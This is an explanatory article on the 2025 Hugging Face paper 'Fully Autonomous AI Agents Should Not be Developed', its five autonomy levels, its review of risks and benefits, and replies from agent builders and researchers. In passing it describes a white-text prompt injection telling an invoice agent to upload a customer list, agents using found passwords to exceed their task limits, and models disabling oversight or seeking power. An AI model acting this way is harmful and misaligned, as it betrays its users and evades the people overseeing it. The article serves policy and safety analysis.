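# "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed": the 2025 Hugging Face paper, its argument and the responses

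## The paper and its five levels of agent autonomy

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build AI agents that act without any human control. They wrote that the risks to people grow as a user hands more control to an agent, so agents that people still partly control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

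All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets, and that also publishes open-source software. Mitchell was its chief ethics scientist and had earlier co-led a team at Google with the researcher Timnit Gebru. Luccioni studied the energy use of AI models, Ghosh worked on AI policy, and Pistilli was an ethicist. Their text is a position paper, in which researchers argue for a view about what their field should do and need not report an experiment. The authors reported none and drew on research literature, product pages, industry surveys and news articles.

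The thesis first appeared on 13 January 2025 in a Hugging Face blog post, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), with an early form of the table of levels. The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 February, in the wording discussed below, and a revision on 20 October. In August 2026 Mitchell and Ghosh returned to the question of human control in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), written with Samir Passi.

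### What counts as an AI agent

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code in response to a prompt. An LLM can only produce text, so to make an agent, a developer puts it inside an ordinary program that reads its output and acts on it. If the output names a search engine and a query, the program runs the search, adds the results to the next prompt, and runs the model again to get the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers when someone types a question, an agent can work remotely and often without supervision, as PBS explains.

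Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A context-specific plan is a series of steps that the system works out for the case at hand, where an older program would follow a script. A non-deterministic environment is one in which the same action can have different results: a website may have changed since yesterday, or a person may not reply to an email. Their example is a request for help in writing a great paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. An ideal agent would split the request into parts, fetch highly cited ICML papers, look up material on the topic and draft an outline. (A footnote adds that the authors used no agents for theirs.)

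An appendix to the paper collects about twenty other definitions of an agent. They range from a standard textbook's, under which anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, to one from a Salesforce page about software that answers customers' inquiries. In most of them, the system can take at least one step without input from its user.

This definition covers more than the fully autonomous agents that the authors oppose. They think well of some semi-autonomous agents, depending on how much autonomy the agent has, how complex its tasks are and what part people play in its work. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, a write-up of a conversation with Mitchell in March 2025, wrongly gives the same sentence as the definition of *fully autonomous* agents. On that reading, the authors would be calling for an end to every program that makes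 its own plans.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" grades agents by autonomy and avoids attributing "agency" to software. Philosophers commonly explain an action by a person's beliefs, desires and capacity to act for reasons. AI agents are not known to have mental states of this kind, so the paper questions whether the word fits. It also argues that, because the philosophical basis for agency in software is so doubtful, agency provides no benefit to weigh against the risks. The paper still uses "agentic" as a label for the levels. Hugging Face's January post uses some mental language for convenience but warns readers that this does not mean the systems have minds.

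### One request on five levels

The paper's table divides autonomy in this sense into five levels, rated from no stars to four, and gives a line of example code for each. The code is schematic and would not run as written, but it shows where in a program the model's output makes a difference. Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper gives five different programs the same request, "deal with the invoices in this mailbox".

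The lowest level is the simple processor, written as `print_llm_output(llm_response)`. The model produces text, the program displays it, and people control everything else. For the invoices, a developer has written a program that opens each message, passes it to the model with a prompt asking for the supplier, the amount and the due date, and prints the answers as a list. The bookkeeper reads the list and makes the payments. If the model gets an amount wrong, the error has no effect until she acts on it.

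In a router, the model's output determines which of two paths the program takes: `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`. For example, the model might check whether each message is an invoice that matches an order. If it is, the program queues it for payment; if not, the program forwards it to the bookkeeper. The developer wrote both paths. In the table's terms, the system controls when a function runs and people control how.

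The next level is the tool call, `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`. The developer supplies a few functions, such as recording an invoice, scheduling a payment and sending a query to a supplier. For each message the model chooses one of them and fills in the details, including the account number and the sum, so a misread digit can now go straight into a payment order. According to the table, the system controls how functions run, while people control "what functions are done". That is hard to reconcile with the code, in which the model also chooses the tool. In the January version of the table, which is clearer, the developer controls which functions are possible and when the program calls one.

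The multi-step agent runs the loop `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. After each step, the model determines what comes next and whether to continue. It may open an invoice, look up the order, find that the price is higher than agreed, write to the supplier, read the reply, schedule the payment and eventually treat the mailbox as done. Nobody has fixed the number or order of these steps in advance. People still decide which functions exist, so the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details if the developer has supplied no function for doing so.

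The fully autonomous agent, `create_code(user_request); execute()`, does not have that limit. Some of the invoices are scans that none of the developer's functions can read, and others are behind a login on a supplier's website. The agent writes and runs one program to read the scans and another to log in and download the missing files. Neither the bookkeeper nor the developer has seen either program. The system now decides which functions exist, and the table lists it alone as being in control.

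Mitchell and colleagues explain in a passage on security why this step matters more than the earlier ones. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can build in protections, such as blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. The wider analysis of values, from accuracy to trust, is also based on the idea that people give up control level by level.

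The scale leaves out some things the bookkeeper would care about. A multi-step agent that asks for her approval before every payment is on the same level as one that never asks, because both loop through the developer's functions. The levels also don't record what an agent can reach, which the paper lists separately under "action surface", meaning the places where an agent can operate. A tool-calling program with access to the firm's bank account could do far more damage than an agent that writes code on an isolated computer.

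The tables and the thesis also differ somewhat on whose control is at stake. The January table names the developer at every level, the February table has only "human", and the thesis is about control that a *user* cedes. In the invoice example, the user and the developer are different people. The bookkeeper never had any say in which functions existed, so at the last step the developer loses that control. The authors describe their levels as one way of categorizing agents and note that several other scales exist, which do not agree on the details.

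### A scale from a library for building agents

The paper adapts its levels from a December 2024 post in which Hugging Face engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf introduced smolagents, the company's open-source library for building agents. The paper's acknowledgements also thank Roucher. A University of Gothenburg blog, *Agents, agents, better agents…*, reproduces the engineers' table, which goes up to three stars. The January post adds a fourth star for a model that writes and runs new code.

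The engineers and the ethicists used the scale differently. The engineers' case for agents, as InfoQ (2025) reported it, was that most real-life problems do not fit a workflow set in advance. On that view, a model with more control over the program can do more of the work. The ethicists used the same scale to describe what people give up as the model gains control.

The library works close to the top of the paper's scale. Its main agent type, CodeAgent, writes its actions as program code, and Hugging Face's *smolagents* documentation describes ways to run that code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Mitchell praised this in the conversation that All Tech Is Human published, saying that ethical thinking had influenced the sandbox approach and that the library comes with information on how to make agents more controllable and keep human oversight.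 She evidently did not regard smolagents as a breach of the paper's recommendation. Whether it is one depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of full autonomy applies.

### Two wordings of full autonomy

The table defines a fully autonomous agent as one whose model "creates & executes new code", while the introduction defines fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code ...". The thesis forbids far more under the table's definition, which also covers agents that write and run code within predefined constraints.

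Under the table's wording, any program that lets a model write and run a script is fully autonomous. This includes a CodeAgent in a sandbox. It also includes the ordinary coding agents that programmers use, as later critics objected. Under the introduction's wording, an agent that writes code within limits set beforehand falls outside the ban. Suppose the script that reads scanned invoices runs on a machine that holds copies of the scans and has no internet connection. This agent is fully autonomous only under the table's wording. The script that logs in to a supplier's website is fully autonomous under both if the agent found the password in an old email and exceeded the limits of its task to use it.

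The introduction is a better guide than the table to what the authors oppose. There they object to "complete freedom for code creation and execution", which an agent in a working sandbox does not have. At the end of the paper, they ask for methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and cannot override the constraints people specify. The table seems to be a simplification, made to fit a scale with one line of code per level.

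But the stricter wording leaves unclear what counts as a constraint. The January post more specifically advised against agents that write and run code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", which suggests something like a list of permitted commands. "Predefined constraints" no longer mentions the developer, and it could cover a sandbox, a spending limit, or a prompt telling the model not to touch bank details. These differ a good deal in strength, since a sandbox without holes stops a forbidden action whatever code the model writes, while an instruction in a prompt works only as long as the model follows it.

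Mitchell and colleagues also became more cautious between January and February. In January they wrote that agents beyond such limits "will be endowed with the ability to override all human control". In February they wrote of "the potential to override human control". The later claim is easier to defend, since code that escapes one limit may still run into another.

Companies use the phrase more loosely than either wording allows. Shortly after the paper came out, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus. Mitchell remarked that its makers advertised it as fully autonomous just after she had urged people to think twice about those words, and she called it an example of what had worried her. The advertising does not settle whether Manus meets the introduction's definition, which depends on what a system is *capable* of. An agent in a sandbox with an undiscovered way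 out would meet that definition even if it had never left, and its developer would in good faith describe it as semi-autonomous.

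## The review of benefits and risks behind the claim

Mitchell and colleagues based their thesis on a review of research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about agents. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they bring, then looked for recurring "value propositions", a marketing term for what a product promises its buyers. They identified 14 values, each linked in the material to a benefit, a risk or both, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each one.

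The entry on consistency is typical. Companies such as Salesforce and Oracle had promoted agents as a way to improve consistency, and the authors grant that software isn't affected by mood, hunger or lack of sleep, so it might treat customers more evenly than a person would. But they cite research that found LLMs highly inconsistent, and they knew of no rigorous work on the consistency of agents themselves. They also see risks in consistency itself. Treating everyone alike can disadvantage people who need more help, and an agent probably has to record and compare its dealings with people to stay consistent, which brings a risk of surveillance. They conclude that the risk rises with autonomy, because people determine less of what the program does.

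The authors call their analysis systematic, but in describing their method they don't say how many documents they read, how they chose them or how they settled disagreements. Another team therefore couldn't repeat the selection, though it could follow the reasoning under each value. The authors say that the list is not exhaustive and that they mean it as a starting point for ethical deliberation.

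Hugging Face's January post included an earlier version of the list, with 16 values. For the February paper, the authors dropped speed and scientific progress and replaced interoperability with flexibility. They also made a larger change by marking how rising autonomy affects each value. The January post had no such marks, but the authors had already written there, in almost the same words as in the paper, that their analysis showed risk growing with autonomy. The marks therefore spell out a judgment they had already made, which isn't necessarily wrong but which the marking did little to test.

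### Nine values against five

The paper uses three marks in its review of 14 values. "Inherent" means that a risk comes from the base model (the LLM on which the agent runs) and is present at every level of autonomy. "Amplified" means that the risk grows with autonomy. "Countervailing" means that more autonomy brings both more risk and more opportunity. Seven of the values are marked "inherent", which can be combined with either of the other two marks.

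| Value | Inherent risk? | With more autonomy | What the authors have in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Risk grows | A wrong output leads to a wrong choice of tool, then to a chain of errors |
| Consistency | Yes | Risk grows | Several sources of variation interact |
| Flexibility | No | Risk grows | An agent with access to a bank account could drain it |
| Humanlikeness | Yes | Risk grows | Users become dependent on a system that seems human |
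| Privacy | No | Risk grows | Personal data slips out of people's control |
| Safety | No | Risk grows | The agent creates processes that its guardrails do not cover |
| Security | No | Risk grows | New code opens breaches that developers did not foresee |
| Trust | Yes | Risk grows | People rely on a system whose other faults have grown |
| Truthfulness | Yes | Risk grows | An agent tailors false information to its readers and posts it widely |
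| Assistiveness | No | Both | Users get more help with less guidance, and some workers lose their jobs |
| Efficiency | No | Both | Users finish more tasks but may spend long hours tracing errors |
| Equity | Yes | Both | Agents may replace workers, or help make workplaces fairer |
| Relevance | No | Both | Results suit the user better and may confirm the user's prejudices |
| Sustainability | Yes | Both | Agents may find new answers to climate problems, while their models use energy and water |

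That makes nine values for which the paper marks only growing risk and five for which it marks both benefits and risks. A longer table in an appendix gives the same totals but swaps two of the values, marking only growing risk for equity and both benefits and risks for humanlikeness. The main text's discussion of humanlikeness fits the appendix's mark somewhat better than the main text's own. It says that every level carries the benefits and risks of seeming human, since even a simple processor can seem human, and it gives no reason why the risk should grow.

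Other marks could also have been different. Under accuracy, the authors write that an accurate system becomes more useful as its autonomy increases, which sounds like a countervailing relationship. Flexibility also brings users more speed and more kinds of help, and the appendix lists a benefit of it at every level. If those two values changed columns, the count would be seven to seven.

The nine also overlap. The authors explain the growing risk to trust by citing flexibility, accuracy, consistency, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness, which all have their own entries. A single leak of a customer's bank details could count under privacy, security, safety and trust. So "nine against five" describes how the authors sorted their material, and reading it as a score would be a mistake.

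### Safety, and the break in security

Of the values reviewed, the authors worry most about safety, because it includes loss of life. They accept that robotic agents might save people from harm by defusing bombs or working in dangerous factories. Their main concern is that actions that look safe individually can be harmful in combination. In the bookkeeper's mailbox, an agent could reasonably update a supplier's contact details from a recent email, and could reasonably send payment queries to the address on file. If the email came from a fraudster, the two steps together would send the firm's correspondence to the fraudster.

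They also doubt that guardrails, the limits meant to prevent such outcomes, can keep up. People write a guardrail for the actions they can foresee, and its scope stays fixed while the agent keeps creating new processes. An agent may find a way around the guardrail, or the guardrail's wording may itself cause problems. The authors consider this risk severe where a guardrail protects lives, as with autonomous surgeons and missile systems. A more everyday worry is that an agent using a computer through the ordinary screen, mouse and menus looks to other software like the user, so it could delete files, impersonate the user on social media or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any warning.

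For most values, the paper describes a gradual change as agents become more autonomous, but for security it describes an abrupt one when an agent begins to write its own code. One risk is hijacking, where an outsider plants instructions that an agent then follows. For example, an agent that processes a firm's invoices might receive one with a line in white text telling it to send the firm's customer list to an outside address. If the agent can use only the functions its developer supplied for recording invoices, scheduling payments and writing to known suppliers, it cannot obey, even if the model treats the line as a genuine order. An agent that writes and runs its own code can write a small program to upload the list. The developer had no chance to block that program, because it did not exist until the agent wrote it. The authors add that thieves can use the stolen information against the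 victim and to choose further targets.

This is the review's best argument for drawing a line at that level, because it rests on a protection that exists below the line but not above it. The protection depends, however, on which functions the developer lists. If one of them sends email to any address, the multi-step agent can leak the customer list too. The developer of a code-writing agent can't list in advance everything it can do, but can still restrict what it can reach. Running the agent in a sandbox with no internet connection would make the upload fail, which is enough to stop the white-text attack.

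### Compounding errors and misplaced trust

The authors expect the consequences of inaccuracy to get worse from level to level. In a tool-calling program, a wrong output can mean a wrong choice of tool. In a multi-step agent, each step builds on the one before, so mistakes accumulate. They give no figures, but a simple calculation (not from the paper) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to clear the mailbox and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 50 steps succeed is

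$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60%. For 10 steps it is about 90%, and for 100 steps about 37%.

Both assumptions affect the result. Errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that misreads one supplier's date format will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. For the same average reliability, clustering leaves more runs free of errors but puts more errors in the rest. Correction matters even more. If a check corrects nine errors out of ten before the next step, each step is in effect 99.9% reliable, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an error rises to about 95%.

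The calculation supports the authors' claim that long chains of unchecked steps are risky. It gives no particular reason to stop at code-writing, though, because a multi-step agent has the same problem. An agent that writes code might even do better on this count, since one script can process all the invoices and replace dozens of separate decisions by the model. (A mistake in the script would then affect every invoice.)

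Better models may not fully solve the problem, because people may trust them too much. The authors found no writing on how agents benefit trust, only demands that developers make systems worthy of it. They point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. A bookkeeper who has checked forty correct payments in a row will probably not look closely at the next one. As agents improve, they make fewer errors, but the person checking their work is more likely to miss each one. The authors do not estimate which effect is larger, which surely depends on the task.

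### The nuclear false alarm

In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues describe a nuclear false alarm. They write that in 1980 computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. However, the footnote cites an article by the news agency UPI about a scare in 1979 at NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. According to the article's title, that scare was one of several, so the authors may have meant a different one, or one of the dates may be wrong.

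Whichever alarm it was, the story supports a narrow claim well: before an irreversible action, a person should be able to check the machine's output against an independent source and refuse to proceed. It offers little evidence about levels of autonomy. The computers reported missiles and people decided how to respond, which puts the computers close to the paper's simple processor. The error was so dangerous because weapons could have been launched in response, and a false reading from the same kind of computer in a weather station would not have carried that risk.

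This is also a case in which human judgment worked. To learn whether people or machines are the safer last check, one would also need cases in which people overruled a correct warning or caused the accident themselves. The authors mention that similar incidents occur throughout history but describe none.

### Two opposing views and three recommendations

The authors respond to two views that differ from their own. One is the common practice, in research and marketing, of discussing agents without distinguishing levels of autonomy. They reply that this has caused confusion and that their scale lets them single out full autonomy as the problem. This reply does little to support the thesis, because someone could accept the scale and still want fully autonomous agents.

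The authors also report arguments for building such agents: that "complete agents" could help people understand human intelligence, that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people at most mental work) could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. One of the authors' sources for the first two arguments is an interview with Alex Garland, who made the film *Ex Machina*. They also cite a 2020 article by Totschnig, who argued that AGI would be fully autonomous if anyone achieved it.

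The authors answer that if people develop AGI, they should do so without full autonomy and always keep some control. This assumes that AGI can exist without full autonomy, which Totschnig denies. If he is right, their position rules out AGI, and they would have to argue that its benefits are not worth the risk. If he is wrong, they still need to show how much of the benefit would remain under human control, which the paper does not attempt. The paper also does not consider a more ordinary reason to let an agent write code, which is that the agent can then handle a task for which no developer has prepared a function. Outside critics later pressed this point.

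The paper ends with three recommendations, which are milder than its title and don't specify who would enforce a ban. The first is for developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy. The second is for technical and policy frameworks for human oversight, with reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on where it operates. The third is for ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

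The request for verification also brings the ban close to a conditional one, under which developers should not build code-writing agents until they can show that the agents' limits hold. If engineers could verify that such an agent cannot exceed its constraints, it would no longer be fully autonomous under the stricter of the paper's two wordings, and the authors would have no objection to it in principle.

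### From rising risk to a ban

Suppose the review is right that risk increases at every level. It still doesn't follow that people should stop before the last one. Driving gets more dangerous with every extra kilometre per hour, and nobody concludes from this alone that cars should stay parked, or that the limit should be 50 and not 80. The choice depends on what the extra speed is worth. For agents, the step from the multi-step agent to the fully autonomous agent is worth taking if it adds more benefit ($B$) than expected harm ($R$):

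$$B_{\text{full}} - B_{\text{multi}} > R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{multi}}.$$

Rising risk alone does not determine which level of autonomy is best, because the answer also depends on how benefits change. In a made-up example, risk rises from 1 to 5 over the five levels. If benefits are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, benefit minus risk is highest for the fully autonomous agent. If benefits are 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, it is highest for the tool call, two levels lower. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also treats autonomy as able to amplify both the benefits and the harms of AI.

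The authors address benefits in one sentence of their conclusion, where they find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. This is hard to reconcile with their own review. Their summary lists assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and (according to some) sustainability as values for which benefits may increase with autonomy. The appendix names benefits at the fully autonomous level itself for six values, including the complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. Perhaps "clear" means proven, since most of these benefits are hopes, but the same standard should then apply to the harms, which the authors call foreseeable and mostly do not document either.

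A more charitable reading is that full autonomy has no clear benefit *over semi-autonomous agents*. Whether this is plausible depends on how full autonomy is defined. If every agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, the claim looks false, because an agent that can write a program to read scanned invoices will finish work that a multi-step agent has to leave undone. The claim is much stronger if only agents that can exceed their constraints are fully autonomous. The firm can have its scans read inside a sandbox and gains little from an agent that can also break out. The argument therefore supports a ban on agents that can exceed their constraints fairly well, but it is a poor case for banning every agent that writes and runs code.

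The appendix raises the opposite difficulty, that the line might belong at a lower level of autonomy. It describes the safety risks of the multi-step agent as already "impossible to predict or prevent", and says that long chains of steps make it impossible to validate what the system does. Taken literally, those are reasons to ban multi-step agents too, though the authors think some semi-autonomous agents may be worth their risks. It is probably better not to take the entries literally, because the table says the simple processor, at the lowest level, has "completely predictable outputs", while the main text says that inconsistency in the base model affects every level. The entries seem to be short descriptions of what each level might be like at its best or worst, and nobody had observed systems at each level to write them.

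The main limit of the evidence is that the review gives no rate of harm for any level of autonomy. It does not count incidents per thousand tasks, estimate their cost, or compare agents with people doing the same work, such as the bookkeeper, who also sometimes mistypes account numbers. A review of documents can establish that writers have identified certain harms and explain how these might come about. The white-text attack, for example, is a real possibility even without statistics, and a developer who reads about it knows what to guard against. But a list of possible harms does not give their size or frequency, and both matter for deciding at which level to stop.

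One could defend a ban without such numbers, because some harms are so grave and permanent that even a small chance of them is unacceptable. The authors come close to this argument when they write about missiles and surgery. It is reasonable for those uses, but it supports a rule about high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. It does not clearly justify banning an agent that writes its own code to sort a mailbox.

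Hugging Face had called for some of the missing evidence in its January post. Its recommendations included rigorously evaluating agents and tracking their effects on individuals, organizations, the economy and the environment, to inform whether and how developers should take them further. The February paper's three recommendations include neither. To test the thesis directly, researchers could give several agents the same mailbox, accounts and degree of supervision, let only some write new code, and count the problems in each group.

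## Replies from agent builders and researchers

The most serious objection a builder could raise is that the paper's table, as worded, would ban every coding agent (one that works by writing and running code), including those made with Hugging Face's own smolagents library. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, an introduction to the library, puts "Code Agents" in the top row of its scale and describes them as systems in which the model acts in code and can define its own tools.

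Under this reading, a ban would give up the advantages of agents that act by writing code. Other agents usually pick a tool by writing its name and settings in a fixed format. Hugging Face prefers code because a model can then nest one action inside another, keep the result of an action (such as a generated image) for later use, and express anything a computer can do. The ban would also cover Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, even when a programmer approves each of its commands.

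Under the introduction's wording, "beyond predefined constraints", all of these agents could be allowed if their limits hold, but Hugging Face acknowledges that they don't always hold. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's CodeAgent runs its code on the user's own machine by default, through a restricted interpreter. The interpreter loads only the packages the user has listed, caps the number of operations and refuses any operation its developers did not define. The company had never seen any damage get past the interpreter, but described it as "not watertight". If a user allows a harmless image-processing package, for example, a malicious model could save thousands of images and fill the hard drive. That code would break none of the interpreter's rules, so even the stricter wording of the ban might not cover it. Hugging Face's later *smolagents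 documentation* describes isolation from the user's machine as the only secure way to run model-written code.

### What builders write about control

Few agent builders seem to have replied directly. Anthropic's two policy posts on trustworthy agents do not mention the Hugging Face paper, and OpenAI's white paper on the subject predates it. These documents set out the companies' positions, but not how they would answer the paper's argument.

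OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* defines such systems as ones that can pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". By this definition, any agent involves some loss of supervision, and the task is to make that safe and accountable. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, Anthropic similarly holds that agents are valuable because they operate independently, but says people should keep control over how agents pursue their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions. For example, an agent that finds a company overspending on software can report this on its own, but should get a person's approval before cancelling any subscriptions. At that time, Claude Code could read the files in its folder freely but had to ask before changing anything, unless the user had given it standing permission.

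Anthropic's rule depends on the stakes of an action, while Mitchell and colleagues' scale depends on who controls the code. In the bookkeeper example, Anthropic's rule would have a person check a large payment before the agent makes it, whether the agent uses the developer's function or a script it wrote itself. The paper's scale treats those two cases differently but doesn't account for the size of the payment.

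Builders also limit how long an agent runs. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes guidance under which agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck, and developers commonly set a maximum number of iterations. Hugging Face's engineers advise against using agents where a fixed program will do. Their example is a surfing-trip website whose customers want either information or a call from the sales team. A search bar and a contact form handle both, with no risk of a model's mistakes. An agent is worth considering for more complicated requests, such as one from a customer who has forgotten his passport, may arrive two days late, and wants to know whether he can still surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance.

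However, the companies don't define "fully autonomous" as the paper does. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes a fully autonomous agent as one that chooses its tools, the order of its tasks and when to stop. In the paper's terms, that is a multi-step agent, one level below the agents Mitchell argues should not be developed. A company could therefore sell "fully autonomous agents" and still follow her recommendation.

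### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang cite the Hugging Face paper's thesis but object to its scale of autonomy levels. They think earlier frameworks, including Mitchell's, wrongly suggest that powerful capabilities belong only at the higher levels. They also think the paper conflates agency with autonomy. They define *agency* as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so an agent with few tools has little of it. They define *autonomy* as the extent to which a developer has designed the agent to operate without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

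They define five levels by the user's role. They keep the model, tools, environment and request (a research report involving generative AI) the same at every level to show that a developer can choose among them.

- An *operator* plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for a search term or a summary.
- A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over at any time.
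- A *consultant* leaves the planning to the agent and gives it feedback, but can't take over directly.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Only an agent whose user acts as an observer is fully autonomous in this sense. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow two exceptions, one for material so complex that the user's interventions would introduce errors, and one for a closed environment that contains the consequences. Mitchell and colleagues make no exceptions in their thesis, but the wording of their introduction would leave agents in closed environments outside the ban.

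The two scales can rank invoice-handling agents in opposite orders. The paper's table puts an agent that writes a script to read scanned invoices at the top level, whatever the bookkeeper does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale depends on her role. She is an operator if she asks for the script and uses it herself, an approver if the agent stops for her consent before paying, and an observer if it clears the mailbox alone. She is also an observer if an agent never consults her but uses only the developer's functions, though the paper's table places that agent one level below the top. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale therefore records the approvals that the paper's table omits, but not what the agent can reach, which they count as agency.

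They propose using the scale to issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, a working agent and a written argument that it operates at a certain level and no higher. The third party would test the agent and issue a certificate for that level, valid for one set of tools and one environment. Other developers could see how much supervision the agent needs before connecting it to their own agents. Adding a tool would require renewing the certificate.

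This last condition is a problem for coding agents, which can write themselves a new tool in the middle of a task. Either the certificate expires every time the agent writes a script, or the certifier has to limit what scripts can do. Those limits are much like the "predefined constraints" in the paper's introduction.

The test they sketch has a weakness too. The evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it fully autonomous if its success rate reaches a threshold on all the main tasks. If the agent fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. But an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and could be rated less autonomous than it is. The test therefore partly measures capability, which they set out to keep separate from autonomy.

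### A line at the agent's goals

In July 2025, six researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden supported a ban in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025). They cite Mitchell's finding that risk rises with autonomy but define full autonomy differently, using three levels from earlier work on control systems. At the first level, a system achieves objectives people set. At the second, it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. Fully autonomous AI is at the third level and lacks "responsible human oversight". By this definition, a coding agent that writes a hundred scripts to clear a mailbox is not fully autonomous, because the goal was the bookkeeper's.

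Their twelve arguments begin with the threat to human existence from an AI that replaces its goal with a harmful one. Several others concern deception and attempts to get around human control. For these, they cite evidence that Mitchell's review did not have, from tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight mechanisms after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. They also reject any time limit on the ban, since some of their arguments would still hold for better systems.

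The argument depends heavily on its definition, though. If full autonomy means a lack of responsible oversight, it follows almost immediately that people should add some. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" leaves the form of that oversight to developers and others in each field. It also says that autonomous weapons on the second level would be enough for an existential threat if nobody oversaw them responsibly, which suggests that the danger starts before the third level. The paper's chart of reported AI incidents, which jump from under 100 to over 600 from February 2023, is also weak support, because it counts media reports about AI of every kind in a period when AI use and press interest in AI were both growing fast.

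The table below applies four definitions of full autonomy to agents that might handle the invoices.

| Agent | The paper's table | The paper's introduction | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Adewumi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes scripts in a secure sandbox and asks before every payment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uses only the developer's functions, never asks, and has an off-switch | No | No | Yes | No |
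| Writes code that can get past its limits, while the bookkeeper can redirect it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses only the developer's functions but sets its own goals, with nobody overseeing it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four agents is fully autonomous by every definition. An agent that met them all would choose its own goals, give nobody a way to redirect it, and write code that could exceed its limits. A ban on such an agent would be much easier to defend than a ban based on any single definition.

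### Advisers in place of agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the current path of agent development for different reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Mitchell's paper, focuses on generalist agents that could do almost any task a person can, above all future ones more intelligent than people.

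They describe several ways people could lose control of such an agent. The developer may specify the goal badly. For example, a bookkeeper might ask for a mailbox with no unpaid invoices, and the agent might delete them. The agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in every test but differs from it in use, or it may take control of the mechanism that rewards it. They add that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. They argue that nobody can say how probable a catastrophe is, and that because the harm would be so severe, the precautionary principle requires avoiding dangerous experiments until people have evaluated the risk.

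This argument doesn't need rates of harm, but it applies only to agents capable of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues themselves say an agent can be made less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions and shortening the period over which it can plan. An agent that handles only invoices, one afternoon at a time, would be limited in all three ways even if it wrote code.

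Their alternative is a research plan for "Scientist AI", a system without goals that generates theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that people build anyway, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is above a set limit.

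Someone could turn a Scientist AI from an adviser into an agent, as developers do with an LLM, by writing a program that repeatedly asks it which action would best serve a goal and then carries out that action. Bengio and colleagues plan safeguards against agency emerging inside the system, but people would still have to refrain from building an agent around it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu favours AI advisers for the sake of workers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), written with Simon Johnson before Mitchell's paper, he argued that much automation displaces people for small gains in productivity, and that machines are often better used to give people better information for their decisions. For the bookkeeper, such a machine might flag an invoice that is higher than the order and leave the payment to her. This argument applies even if the agent works properly, since an agent that pays every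 invoice correctly is the most likely to replace her.

### Whether people can keep watch

Mitchell and colleagues prefer agents over which people keep some control, so their position depends on people being able to use that control. Evidence from 2026 is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. The company had added a mode in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for approval first. Four months later it announced that, on most subscription plans, an automated classifier would replace the requests by default and block actions that looked irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

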